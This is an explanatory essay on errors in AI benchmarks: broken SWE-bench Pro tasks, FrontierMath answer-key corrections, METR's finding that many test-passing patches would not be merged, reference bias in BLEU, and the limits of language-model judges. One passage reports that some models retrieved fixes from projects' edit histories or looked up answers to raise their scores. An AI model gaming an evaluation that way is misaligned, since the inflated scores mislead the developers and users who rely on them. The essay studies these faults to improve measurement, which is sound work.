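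In this audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked every task in the public set, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks classed as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. The 30% estimate falls between the two. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the audit doesn't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed.

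Of the 30% of the benchmark's tasks that are broken, some have tests that are too lenient, which let incomplete work pass. Lenient tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding these, about 23% to 25% of the tasks have faults that could cause a correct solution to fail. This gives a ceiling of roughly 75% to 77%, rather than 70%, while a model had already reached 80.3%. A separate audit of the whole set, in the forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

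The top score is still a little above OpenAI's ceiling. Some models may have guessed the names the tests required, and some looked up the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' edit histories. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, the coding-tool maker Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor closed off the edit history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

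If those second-hand figures are right, most of the copying made no difference to the score. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the model lost only 14 points when it couldn't look them up, so it could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Its score of 73.0% without lookups is also just below the ceiling of 75% to 77%, as expected if the extra points came from copying. However, Cursor and OpenAI may have run the benchmark differently.

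### An answer key that looked like a wall

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has an answer key instead of a test suite. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula.

When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch released a second version in June, after a human review. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350, which is 42%, or six times the first estimate. This figure applies to the whole benchmark, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%.

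The errors probably distorted at least one forecast. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch pooled more than 120 runs of various models and found that 165 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers, or 57%, had been solved at least once. Epoch guessed that further runs of the same models would not raise this share to 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

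The later audit found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving 57% without any. Models had also solved 57%, but the match is partly coincidence, since they may have solved some faulty problems and missed some sound ones. Still, errors in the answer key probably explain much of what looked like a limit on the models' mathematical ability. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on these tiers, according to Epoch AI. If Epoch hadn't corrected the key, scores would soon have levelled off well short of 100%.

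Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings much the same. The formula predicts this result when the scorer rejects every model's correct work at about the same rate.

The correction's effect on a given model's score is harder to determine. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The arithmetic supports a smaller effect. A score of 35% means 17 of the 48 private problems, and about 29 of the 48 were free of errors. If all 17 successes were among those 29, GPT-5.5 had solved 59% of the sound problems, so the correction alone should have raised its score to about that level. The two scores come from different reports, and luck or different settings could account for the rest.

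### Code that passes and that nobody would merge

False acceptance is harder to find because people rarely examine answers that a scorer has marked right. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has twice examined such answers on coding tasks.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects, each of which had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and found that none could be merged (added to a project's official code) without substantial further work.

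Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, which is too few for a reliable rate. One of them didn't do its main job properly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took.

METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is larger and more careful. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch that somebody submits for a project to merge.) Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 95 issues. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. It also mixed in 47 of the human-written patches that the projects had merged.

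The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's result by the human result. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

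Whether all of this counts as scorer error depends on what the score is meant to measure. Some patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, and any sensible definition of success would exclude them. Others worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. A test suite can't be expected to catch bad style, and a user who needs a quick script may not care about it. But style matters if the score is used to claim that a model can resolve issues in real projects, because maintainers won't merge code they would struggle to look after.

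METR warns against treating the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might also have solved many of the style problems.

METR also checked for wrongly rejected patches, and its result seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The standards also differed, since OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject working code, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch. A patch that works but is clumsy would count as wrongly rejected only under OpenAI's standard.

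### Why false acceptance can rise

METR's counts give a rough estimate of α. Across the five models, 265 of 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. Subtracting the adjusted gap of 24 points leaves a success rate of about 32% by the maintainers' standard. The other 68% of attempts were inadequate, including the 24% that passed the tests anyway. That makes α about 24/68, or 35%, compared with the 2% assumed in the worked example above.

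The share of bad work that passes the tests, α, depends on how bad the work is, so it can't stay at 35% for every model. If it did, a model that never wrote a good patch would score 35%, but most of its code would crash and score nothing.

The main reason to expect α, the share of poor work that passes the tests, to rise as models improve is that their failures become harder to detect. A weak model's failures are mostly obvious, and tests catch those well. A stronger model's failures are more often near misses, such as a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks something the tests don't cover. METR saw a similar shift between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The share of fully acceptable patches hardly changed, but many patches moved from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as the only complaint.

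The effect can be large even if reviewers accept the same share of every model's passing patches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. If maintainers would merge 55% of each model's passing patches after the adjustment, α is 17% for the older model and 47% for the newer one. The gap between test score and true success rate grows from 14 to 30 points.

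METR suggested in 2025 that training might also widen the gap between test scores and usefulness. Developers now train many models with rewards from automatic checks, and these models get better at whatever the checks cover. The gap can widen without deliberate tuning to a benchmark or access to its hidden tests, since most tests of this kind check similar things. But METR also saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and style, so those skills may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

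The direct evidence that the gap has grown is weak. In METR's 2026 data, the maintainers' verdicts improved more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The trend ran the other way in one of the three projects, and METR calls the finding fragile.

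The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better* draws the much bolder conclusion from the same data that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. Its evidence is that a flat merge rate fits the five models slightly better than a rising one. But the last three models were also close together on the automated tests, with 60, 61 and 63 passes out of 95, so there was little improvement for any measure to detect. The newest of the five dates from September 2025, so the data don't cover later models.

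### Correcting the items

When an audit finds faulty items, the obvious remedy is to fix or remove them, which worked well for FrontierMath. The corrections raised the highest score a model could achieve, so the best models could show more of their ability. A failure on the corrected version is also better evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

Finding faulty benchmark problems takes a lot of skilled labour. The original screening for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 reviews, and at least 16% of the surviving problems still had serious faults. The later audit took at least 828 more reviews of 138 problems. AI models can now do much of the searching, as they did for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI and Epoch both relied on people for the final review.

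Correcting a benchmark also means that new scores are no longer comparable with older ones. If the error rates α and β were known, anyone could convert an old observed score S into the true score, a = (S − α)/(1 − α − β). But β depends on which faulty items a particular model would have solved, so no single conversion works for every model. A corrected problem may also be easier or harder than the original. Epoch handles this by keeping the old version as a separate benchmark, labeled "v1, old".

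The cleanest solution is to rerun the old models on the new items, provided the models are still available and someone will pay for the runs. A cheaper option is to compare old and new models only on the items that didn't change. FrontierMath has 203 unchanged items, enough for a useful comparison if Epoch has kept the results for each problem.

Even when a benchmark hasn't been corrected, scores reported under its name may come from different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch considers the effect of its own exclusions negligible, but a model that scored 75% on 477 tasks would score only 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the other 23.

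A more ambitious remedy is to replace the tests with a better scorer. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, asked more than 20 maintainers to write criteria for what they would merge, and built a benchmark called FrontierCode from those criteria. Hyrax (2026) reports that each task took over 40 hours, or more than 6,000 hours for all 150. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any in METR's sample, scored about 51%. This is one company's benchmark, described on another company's blog, with no direct comparison to ordinary tests, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

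Most corrections also deal with only one kind of mistake. Auditors usually start with the items that models fail, where they find correct work marked wrong. Fixing those items raises scores but leaves poor work marked right. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, the false rejection rate β is 5%, and the false acceptance rate α is 35%, close to the estimate from METR's data. The model scores 71%. If an auditor repairs every false rejection but no false acceptances, the score rises to 74%, further from the true rate. To avoid this, auditors also need to check a random sample of the answers that passed.

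## Metrics that compare outputs with a human reference text

A sentence can have many good translations, and an article many good summaries, so nobody can list every output that deserves full marks. Evaluators usually have a person write one good version, called the *reference*, and score a model's output by how closely it resembles that version. This works while models are clearly worse than the person, because outputs closer to the reference are then usually better. Once a model writes as well as the person did, it may lose points for differences that aren't faults.

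### How BLEU scores a translation

The best-known reference-based metric is BLEU, which researchers proposed in 2002 for machine translation and have hardly changed since. It takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the output and checks whether the same run occurs in the reference. A run that appears once in the reference can be matched only once, so a system gains nothing by repeating it. This gives four shares, p₁ to p₄, which BLEU combines as follows:

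BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short outputs. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was sure of. B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, B is e^(1 − R/C), where R is the length of the reference and C is the length of the output.

Suppose the reference is "the doctor told him to take the tablets twice a day", and two systems translate the same original sentence.

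| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor told him to take the tablets once a day | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 74 |
| the doctor advised him to take the tablets two times a day | 9/12 | 6/11 | 3/10 | 2/9 | 41 |

The first translation gets the dose wrong and scores 74. The second is correct but scores 41, because it loses marks for "advised" and "two times", which are good choices but differ from the reference.

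BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set, often of about 2,000 sentences. Differences in wording between a good translation and the reference then matter less, provided they affect all systems about equally. They still matter if one system habitually phrases things differently from the person who wrote the references. BLEU was designed for use with several references, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that researchers in recent years have used only one.

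ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, also counts shared words and phrases, but mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Another metric, chrF, compares runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for the right word with a different ending. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare words by numerical representations of their meaning, so "pills" counts as close to "tablets". Learned metrics such as COMET use a model trained on past human ratings. Given the source text, the reference and a new translation, the model predicts the rating that the translation would get.

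### Strong agreement overall, little among the best

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run an annual contest for metrics since 2007. In 2019, human raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and the organisers averaged the ratings for each translation system after adjusting for how strict each rater was. They calculated the correlation, r, between these averages and each metric's scores. An r of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

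Across all the systems in the 2019 contest, the leading metrics had correlations with human judgments as high as 0.9. Ma and colleagues, who reported the results, also recalculated the correlations after removing more and more of the worst systems. For seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they did this, and among the best four systems it was around zero or negative. This looked alarming because researchers mostly use metrics to choose between good systems.

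Mathur and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that system quality did not explain the pattern well. In four language pairs, the best systems came close to human performance, so the correlation should have fallen in all four if metrics fail on strong systems. It fell for German–English and English–German, but stayed the same for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also fell for English–Kazakh, whose best systems were far from human quality.

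Mathur and colleagues then calculated the correlation between metric scores and human judgments for groups of a fixed size, starting with the worst systems and moving up one place at a time. For German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth. Replacing the fifth-ranked system with the top-ranked one changed the correlation to −1. Correlations were steadier in larger groups and did not consistently decline toward the top. They concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show whether metrics get less reliable as systems improve.

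A correlation computed from four points is especially uninformative. If a metric's scores were unrelated to quality scores and both were normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely in a sample of four, so one sample in ten would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9.

### Why a narrower range lowers the correlation

Even with plenty of systems, the correlation would be lower among the best ones because they are closer together in quality, an effect called *range restriction*. Similarly, a bathroom scale that is usually accurate to within two kilograms would rank the members of a family well but would rank boxers in the same weight class poorly.

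To calculate the effect, suppose that a metric's score is a straight-line function of quality plus random error. In the full group, a share r² of the variation in scores comes from quality and 1 − r² comes from error. If a smaller group has a spread of quality only u times as wide, the part due to quality shrinks to r²u², while the error stays the same. The new correlation is therefore:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

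| Spread of quality compared with the full group (u) | Correlation, if r = 0.9 in the full group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 |

If r is 0.9 and the systems' human scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the metric's random error is equivalent to about 4.8 points of quality. The metric is just as accurate when it compares only the best systems, but an error that is small compared with 10 points is large compared with the 2-point spread among those systems when u is 0.2.

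Small samples make this worse. When the underlying correlation is 0.38, a sample of four systems gives a negative correlation about 26% of the time. If all 18 language pairs had that underlying correlation, four or five would have shown negative correlations among their top four systems even if nothing was wrong with how the metric scored those systems.

Outliers raise a metric's correlation with human scores, because a system that is far worse than the rest widens the range of quality and almost any metric can spot it. English–German had 22 systems, two of them outliers. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten systems, every metric's correlation was above 0.97 whenever the sample included the most extreme outlier. They then removed both outliers, which they had identified by how far each system's human score lay from the median.

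Their results make it possible to check the formula. Rearranging it gives the value of u that would explain each metric's fall.

| Metric (English–German) | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers | Value of u that explains the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| TER (counts edits needed) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ESIM (learned) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
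| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| YiSi-2 (no reference) | 0.92 | −0.01 | None |

The correlations of all five reference-based metrics fell by about as much as they would if the range had shrunk to a little over a third of its former width. The narrower range therefore seems enough to explain all five falls, without supposing that any of these metrics works worse on the better systems. YiSi-2, however, should have kept a correlation of about 0.63 but had none, which suggests that its earlier correlation came almost entirely from separating one terrible system from the rest. The fit is looser for English–Kazakh, where the same calculation gives values from 0.24 to 0.52, but only nine systems remained there after Mathur and colleagues removed the outliers.

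Removing outliers can also raise a correlation. Most metrics had overrated a poor Gujarati–English system, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Removing such a system hides a real error in the metrics, so Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

A falling correlation with human ratings is not enough to show that a metric has become biased. The evidence is stronger if the metric consistently favours one kind of system, or if it loses more accuracy among good outputs than their narrower range of quality explains. Researchers can also test for bias by changing the reference while keeping the translations and human ratings the same, or by checking how the metric scores translations that experts consider free of errors.

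### When the reference is the problem

BLEU's low scores for rule-based systems were an early sign of real bias. These systems translated with hand-written grammars and dictionaries, and they scored low because their wording was often unusual, even when it was fluent and accurate. Mathur and colleagues suggest this may be why BLEU agreed poorly with human judgments of translation between English and German for most of 2006 to 2012. By 2016 few rule-based entries remained, and newer systems had mostly overtaken them.

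Human references also have a style of their own, which linguists call *translationese*, because translators tend to keep the word order and vocabulary of the original. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives the example of a headline about the bells of St. Martin's falling silent as churches in Harlem struggle. The typical German translation keeps the English order, bells first, then churches. One of the paper's paraphrases begins with the churches' problems, which then silence the bells. A system that wrote this paraphrase would lose points when scored against the typical translation.

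Freitag and colleagues tested how much this matters on the same 22 English–German systems from 2019. They commissioned a second set of ordinary references and asked linguists to paraphrase both sets as much as possible without changing the meaning. BLEU's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.88 when calculated with the original references and 0.91 when calculated with paraphrases of them. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, rose from 0.72 to 0.79, which means that BLEU put roughly 24 of the 231 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human raters, instead of 32.

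The improvement is small and comes from one language pair, so luck may account for some of it. Range restriction can't explain it, because the systems and human ratings were the same each time. The paraphrases helped even though raters considered them slightly less accurate than the original references (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), so a more accurate reference is not always better for evaluation. Using two ordinary references at once helped less than the paraphrases did, probably because both had the same translated style.

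This bias can hide progress in how naturally a system writes. Back-translation, for example, trains a system on additional good text in the target language, paired with machine translations of it into the source language. Earlier studies that Freitag and colleagues cite found that back-translation could make output more fluent to human readers while barely changing BLEU scores.

### Good translations that score badly

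Translations are now often good enough for researchers to study the best ones separately. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) used data in which professional annotators had marked every error. A translation loses one point for a minor error and five for a major one. In these datasets, between 19% and 63% of translations had no errors.

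Agrawal and colleagues tested how well metrics rank several translations of the same text, first with all the translations and then with only those without major errors. In the 2023 English–German data, every metric did worse on the translations without major errors, even though the samples were the same size. BLEU's correlation fell from 0.303 to 0.146 and COMET's from 0.461 to 0.202. The researchers point out that good translations lie in a narrow range and often tie, which could explain the lower correlations.

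The narrower range probably doesn't explain all of the drop. When correlations are this low, the range-restriction formula implies that every metric's correlation should fall by roughly the same fraction. BLEU's fell by 52%, while that of GEMBA-MQM, which has GPT-4 mark errors without a reference, fell by only 20%, from 0.462 to 0.368. Some of that difference may come from ties, since a metric that counts errors can give two faultless translations the same score. Still, the comparison suggests that BLEU and COMET are particularly weak at scoring good translations.

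Agrawal and colleagues also examined how metrics score error-free translations. Nine of the 15 metrics scored them below 0.99 on a scale where 1 is best, and BLEU and chrF gave the lowest scores. A BLEU score therefore can't be read as a percentage of perfection. These low scores distort BLEU's rankings only if some systems' good translations resemble the reference less than others' do.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared news summaries by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was only prompted for the task, with summaries by earlier models, including one trained on thousands of reference summaries. People preferred GPT-3's summaries, but reference-based metrics gave them lower scores. The trained model had an advantage under ROUGE because it had learned to write in the style of the references, which readers did not value as highly.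 The metric favoured the kind of system that people liked less, which is much stronger evidence of bias than a low correlation among similar systems. References may not be the only cause, though, because metrics that didn't use them also failed to evaluate GPT-3's summaries reliably.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

The old metrics did surprisingly well in WMT's 2025 contest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compares metrics on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. The organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate. In the table, "ranking systems" is the metric's agreement with people about which of two systems is better, weighted by how certain each comparison is. An uninformative metric gets about 0.5. "Ranking outputs" is agreement about different translations of the same passage.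 Both columns are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Metric | Type | Ranking systems | Ranking outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Language model, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Language model, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Language model, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Word meanings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
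| BLEU | Shared words | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Learned from ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Language models acting as judges were best at ranking translation systems. On individual passages, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore ranked highest, ahead of the learned metrics that had done better in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't have a full explanation. COMET did poorly partly because developers had tuned some of the translation systems to score well on metrics like it. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, level with BLEU.

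These averages are weak evidence about the strongest systems, because the entries ranged from near-perfect translations to text in the wrong language or script, and a wide range in quality makes ranking easier. Language pairs where machines had overtaken the human reference provide more relevant evidence. The organisers had people rate the references alongside the machine translations, and the reference came between 11th and 13th of 19 for English–Chinese and between 9th and 11th for English–Russian. A metric that rewards similarity to such a reference rewards similarity to a mid-ranked translation.

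Lavie and colleagues compared three language pairs with poor reference translations to five where the reference was clearly the best translation. On the pairs with poor references, agreement with human judgments of the systems was 0.151 lower for BLEU and 0.163 lower for YiSi-1. It was only 0.030 lower for GPT-4.1, which didn't see the reference, and at least 0.16 higher for several smaller judge models. A narrower range of translation quality would have tended to lower agreement for all of them, so the poor references probably caused much of the loss for BLEU and YiSi-1. However, the two groups also differ in language, and the pairs with good references include Estonian and Icelandic, which small language models may handle less well.

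Comparisons between similar systems also need larger score differences than researchers usually require. In the 2025 data, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems had an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning that BLEU would probably show it again on similar texts. The gap had to reach 3.0 points for an 80% chance that the human ratings also differed significantly, yet many researchers treat 0.5 points as meaningful. A repeatable BLEU gain can therefore be too small for people to notice, or people may not consider it an improvement at all.

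By 2026, references were no longer central to the contest. Garland (2026) notes in *Pterodactyl*, which describes one of the entries, that judge models that work without references had been gaining ground. The organisers' findings paper, listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, calls compact open models "competitive quality evaluators" in its title. This fits the results in *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, where judge models with under 30 billion parameters agreed with human judgements of systems more closely than traditional neural metrics did.

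The organisers also relied less on metrics to choose which systems people would evaluate. In the 2025 contest, an automatic filter had let through systems that wrote in the wrong language or script. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every translation system in the 2026 contest, with no preselection by metrics. The evaluation contest added a task in which metrics had to identify error-free passages, the kind of output that Agrawal and colleagues had found metrics poor at recognising.

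The references also changed. In 2025, professional translators wrote them from scratch. According to the WMT26 task description (2026), the 2026 references were either machine translations corrected by people or unedited machine translations. A corrected translation usually keeps much of the machine draft's wording, so BLEU may now favour systems that write like the one that produced the draft.

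## Language models as judges of other models

A *judge model* is a language model that marks or compares other models' outputs. The judge models that did well in the translation contests can mark almost any kind of text because they don't need an answer key or a reference. Unlike BLEU, a judge model can treat "twice a day" and "two times a day" as the same dose. But its own abilities are limited, and its verdicts can become less informative as the models it marks match and then surpass it.

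### From verdicts to a score

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the basic procedure as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J receives an output x with context C and returns a verdict ŷ. The context normally contains the question and instructions, and may also contain a correct solution or a rubric that lists what a good answer should include.

A judge model can score one answer at a time, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. The evaluator then averages the scores or calculates each model's *win rate*, which is how often it won. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts with human preferences, partly on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Because human annotation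 is slow and expensive, evaluators quickly adopted model judges, and developers now also use the judges' verdicts as rewards in training.

The order of the answers can affect a judge model's verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs and Claude-v1 for 24%. They dealt with this by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped, and recording a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

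Swapping the order of the answers removes the advantage of going first, but it doesn't show which answer is better when the judge simply picks the first one. Suppose a new model gives slightly better answers than an old one to all 100 questions. The judge picks the new model's answer on 40 of them in either order, and whichever answer comes first on the other 60. After swapping, the new model has 40 wins and 60 ties, as if most of the answers were equally good. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that corrections for bias can understate real improvements if they turn moderate differences into ties.

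### Win rates against a fixed baseline

Evaluators often compare every new model with one older model's saved answers, called the *baseline*. The resulting win rate has a ceiling, for the same reason that other bounded scores do. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which in its simplest form is:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − θ₀))

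Here θ is the quality of the model's answers and θ₀ is the quality of the baseline's. This is the logistic curve from the discussion of saturation, with the baseline's quality in place of the item's difficulty, and it flattens near 100% in the same way. A narrow win also adds as much to the score as a large one. If the judge picks the worse answer 4% of the time even when the difference is obvious, the score's ceiling is 96%.

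A stronger baseline restores the resolution but changes the scale. In this example, model B's answers replace the old baseline:

| Model | Win rate against the old baseline | Win rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% |
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 95% | 68% |
| D | 99% | 92% |

C's lead over B grows from 5 points to 18, although neither model has changed. A 68% win rate against the new baseline is better than 90% against the old one, so a win rate means little unless the baseline is named.

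The order of the models stays the same here because the formula puts all answers on a single scale of quality. Real judges may not. If a judge gives higher scores to detailed answers, two detailed models could look equally good against a terse baseline but differ against a detailed one. Changing the baseline might then change the models' ranking as well as the gaps between their scores.

### When the model is better than its judge

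A strong model may solve a problem by a method that the judge can't verify, and get no credit for it. Its mistakes may also be harder to spot. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argues that as models advance, their answers become more sophisticated and require stronger judges.

A judge can miss errors even in problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. In some of these cases, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was marking misled it. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3, but using a reference means that someone must again write a correct answer.

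Suppose the same judge scores two models. It accepts 95% of correct answers from both, but the stronger model's mistakes are more convincing.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 90% | 40% |
| Judge's agreement with the truth | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 52.5% | 91.5% |
| Correlation between verdict and truth | 0.85 | 0.38 |

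The judge agrees with the truth almost as often on the stronger model as on the weaker one, and its estimate of the success rate is closer to the true rate. But most of that agreement is easy to reach, because 90% of the stronger model's answers are correct and a judge that approved every answer would be right 90% of the time.

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend evaluating a judge by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. This difference is the slope of the error formula for answer keys, and it gives the fraction of a real gap between two models that appears in their scores. In the example, it falls from 0.85 to 0.35. If a second strong model had a true success rate of 95% and the judge made errors at the same rates, the real gap of 5 points would appear as a gap of less than 2 points in the scores.

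Evaluators who choose a judge by accuracy alone can also pick the worse one. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on data in which 8.3% of the responses broke safety rules. The first was 90% accurate but caught 57% of the violations, while the second was 85% accurate and caught 76%. The second would also preserve more of a real difference in violation rates between models, 61% rather than 49%.

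### Shared mistakes

A judge's errors distort scores even more when the models it grades share them. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right, plus 10 more, and scores 90 because its 10 wrong answers match the judge's. Model B gets all 100 right but scores 80, because it loses a mark on each of the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

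Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers every question that the judge does. They illustrate it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using GPT-4's answers as the key to mark Claude Sonnet and hypothetical versions of it, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B to mark the ten leading models on MMLU. The judge answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting order was badly scrambled, without being fully reversed.

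This kind of marking favours the judge and related models, even though style doesn't affect the score. A copy of the judge scores 100%, and a related model gains marks whenever it picks the same wrong option as the judge.

Self-preference is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to establish a bias. They add that a controlled test is difficult because rewriting one model's answer in another's style may change its quality. Dorner and colleagues cite later studies in which models did rate their own outputs more highly than others'. I would avoid using a judge from the same family as one of the models being compared until the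 evaluator has checked for self-preference.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator who knows a judge's average error can subtract it. Suppose a judge marks 10,000 of a model's answers and accepts 84%. People then label a separate random sample of 400 answers, of which the judge accepts 83% and the people accept 78%. The judge's acceptance rate is about 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 79%.

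This method is called *prediction-powered inference*. If s is the human mark and s̃ is the judge's, the estimate is:

mean of s̃ over the large sample + mean of (s − s̃) over the labelled sample

The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but its precision depends mostly on the small human-labelled sample. For the stronger model in the table, it would be noisier than an estimate from the human marks alone, because the difference between the judge's and human marks varies more (a variance of 0.105) than the human marks do (0.090). Evaluators can avoid this by giving the judge less weight.

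With the best possible weight and unlimited judge verdicts, the judge makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. Dorner and colleagues call this the sample efficiency factor. A correlation of 0.6 gives a factor of about 1.6, so 100 labels would be worth roughly 160. The factor is 3.6 for the weaker model in the table and only 1.2 for the stronger one.

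Dorner and colleagues' main theorem limits this factor. Let b be the model's true success rate and A be the share of its answers that the judge grades correctly. If 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. In that case, the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts it gives.

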